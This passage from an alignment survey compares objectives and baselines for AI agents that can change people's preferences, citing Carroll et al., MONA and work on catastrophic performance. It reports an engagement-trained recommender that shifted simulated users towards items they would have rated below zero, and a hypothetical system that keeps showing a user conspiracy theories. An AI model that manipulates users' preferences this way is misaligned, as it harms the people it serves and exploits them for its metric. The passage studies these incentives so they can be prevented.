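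They trained a recommender on simulated users whose tastes could shift towards content that made their clicks easier to predict. One version maximized long-term engagement. The other gave equal weight to engagement, the value of the same items under users' initial preferences, and the value of those items under users' natural preferences.

| Value of the items users chose, judged by | Engagement only | With both baselines |
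|---|---|---|
| The preferences users ended up with | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The system trained on engagement alone led users to like items they would otherwise have found worse than useless. Avoiding this reduced engagement by about 30 percent. Unlike a path-specific objective, this method uses the baseline preferences only to judge the items. Users still choose items according to the preferences the system has given them, so part of the route through preferences stays open. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that the method penalizes some harmless changes.

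*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight objectives for agents that can change people's preferences, and groups the path-specific objective with those based on natural shifts. One example shows why freezing preferences can be worse than using natural shifts as the baseline. An AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 at first but at +100 once he becomes a believer, and he returns to his original views if the system leaves him alone. If Bob is already a believer when the designer freezes his preferences, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories forever. With the natural-shift baseline, the system scores every step after the first by the views he would have returned to, so it stops showing him the theories.

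But natural preferences can also be a poor guide. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. Left alone, he never pursues it, so his natural preferences still favour poetry. An assistant that follows them would push him into a life he dislikes and keep him there. Under this baseline, an assistant also gets no credit for improving someone's preferences beyond their natural course, which may be the purpose of a tutor or a therapist.

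Carroll and colleagues suggest a stricter test, under which a policy should be at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. In many cases only inaction passes. They also admit that inaction is hard to define in practice.

### Avoiding or fixing the choice

MONA needs no baseline, but Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent still has a control incentive over the state its current action produces. For example, if a single article can change a user's tastes and so win approval immediately, the agent has a reason to change those tastes.

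*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a baseline in which nobody deploys the agent and people carry on with their lives. This differs from deploying an agent that does nothing because, as Lindner and colleagues note, an agent's mere presence can affect the environment. Marklund and colleagues point out that people tend to move the world towards states they prefer, which is a reason not to freeze the baseline at the moment of deployment. They add a second, lower reference point, which is the value of a simple course of events unrelated to what people want. Breaking a vase brings the value of the outcome slightly below the no-agent baseline, while a catastrophe brings it much of the way down to the second reference point.

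The choice of baseline can make the same action look better or worse, so it also matters who chooses it. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme that charges an agent's operator for side effects, measured against a default action. The contract sets the default in advance so that the operator cannot later pick the one that gives the smallest charge.
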